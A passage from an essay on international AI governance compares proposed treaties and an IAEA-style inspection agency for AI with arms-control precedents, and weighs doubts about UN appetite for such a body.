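The most distinctive part of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign that began in 2024, is the procedure it proposes. It wants the United States and China to lead in starting something like the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, so that no single state could block a treaty's text and drafting by consensus would not go on endlessly. But Baruch won his vote without binding the Soviet Union, and the American states that rejected the Constitution in 1787 and 1788 were not bound by it until they ratified it.

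There is no clear historical precedent for any of these schemes. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since 1868 and found none in which major powers accepted verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The ban on biological weapons is not an exception, because its main signatories had nuclear weapons as a substitute and the treaty has no inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their own proposed agreement does not yet exist.

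### Would an inspection agency be enough?

An AI agency less ambitious than the one proposed in 1946 would have a better precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. It owns none of the facilities, and countries without nuclear weapons accept its monitoring partly because they get help with nuclear power in return.

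Emery-Xu and colleagues judge that a similar bargain is the most feasible one for AI. The few countries with the most advanced systems would agree on how to use them and keep the technology from spreading, and other countries would get access to the benefits. Powerful states would like this because it preserves their position. It would also need less intrusive inspection, because tracking chips across borders is easier than checking what happens inside a rival's laboratory. Cheating would be less tempting, since a tenth state with a dangerous technology changes the balance of power much less than the first one did.

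Even if other countries were kept out of the AI race, the United States and China could go on racing each other. Their race would still be unsafe if a more capable AI, unlike another warhead, were always worth the extra risk.

Chesterman doubts that governments want even this much, writing that there is "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the atomic energy agency. The UN secretary-general backed the idea of such an agency for AI in 2023, but UN members did not mention one in the Global Digital Compact they adopted in September 2024. They asked only for a proposal for a small coordinating office that would draw on existing resources. UN bodies also deal badly with private companies, which build most advanced AI, and often oppose letting them take part directly.

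Chesterman holds this view even though he argued for an international AI agency in 2021 and was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI. Events since his essay mostly support him, including Trump's rejection in Shenzhen of global rules.

But his evidence is strongest against a new UN agency. The United States and China set up their incident channel without such an agency, and MIRI's council would also begin with just those two countries. They could take a useful step before agreeing on any limit. Each could fit power meters to a few of its own data centres and let the other's engineers try to make the meters give false readings.
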